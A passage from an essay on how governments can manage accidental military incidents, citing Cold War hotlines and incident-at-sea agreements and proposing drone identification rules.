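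Once something has gone wrong, the governments need a way to talk. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after a crisis in which important messages had taken hours to arrive. A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the United States after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon. The other side also has to believe the caller. In Payne's simulation, a side that announced an accident could not have proved it. A real government could support its claim by switching off the battery that fired, in view of the other side's satellites, or by handing over part of the system's log.

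Governments can agree on some safeguards before a crisis. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required their ships to keep clear of each other, barred simulated attacks and provided for regular meetings where officers could review what had gone wrong. In 2014, China and the United States adopted voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The 1972 rules depend on a crew that can see a signal and answer it. A new agreement could require each drone to broadcast that nobody is aboard, and name an officer whom the other side can call when it strays across a border.
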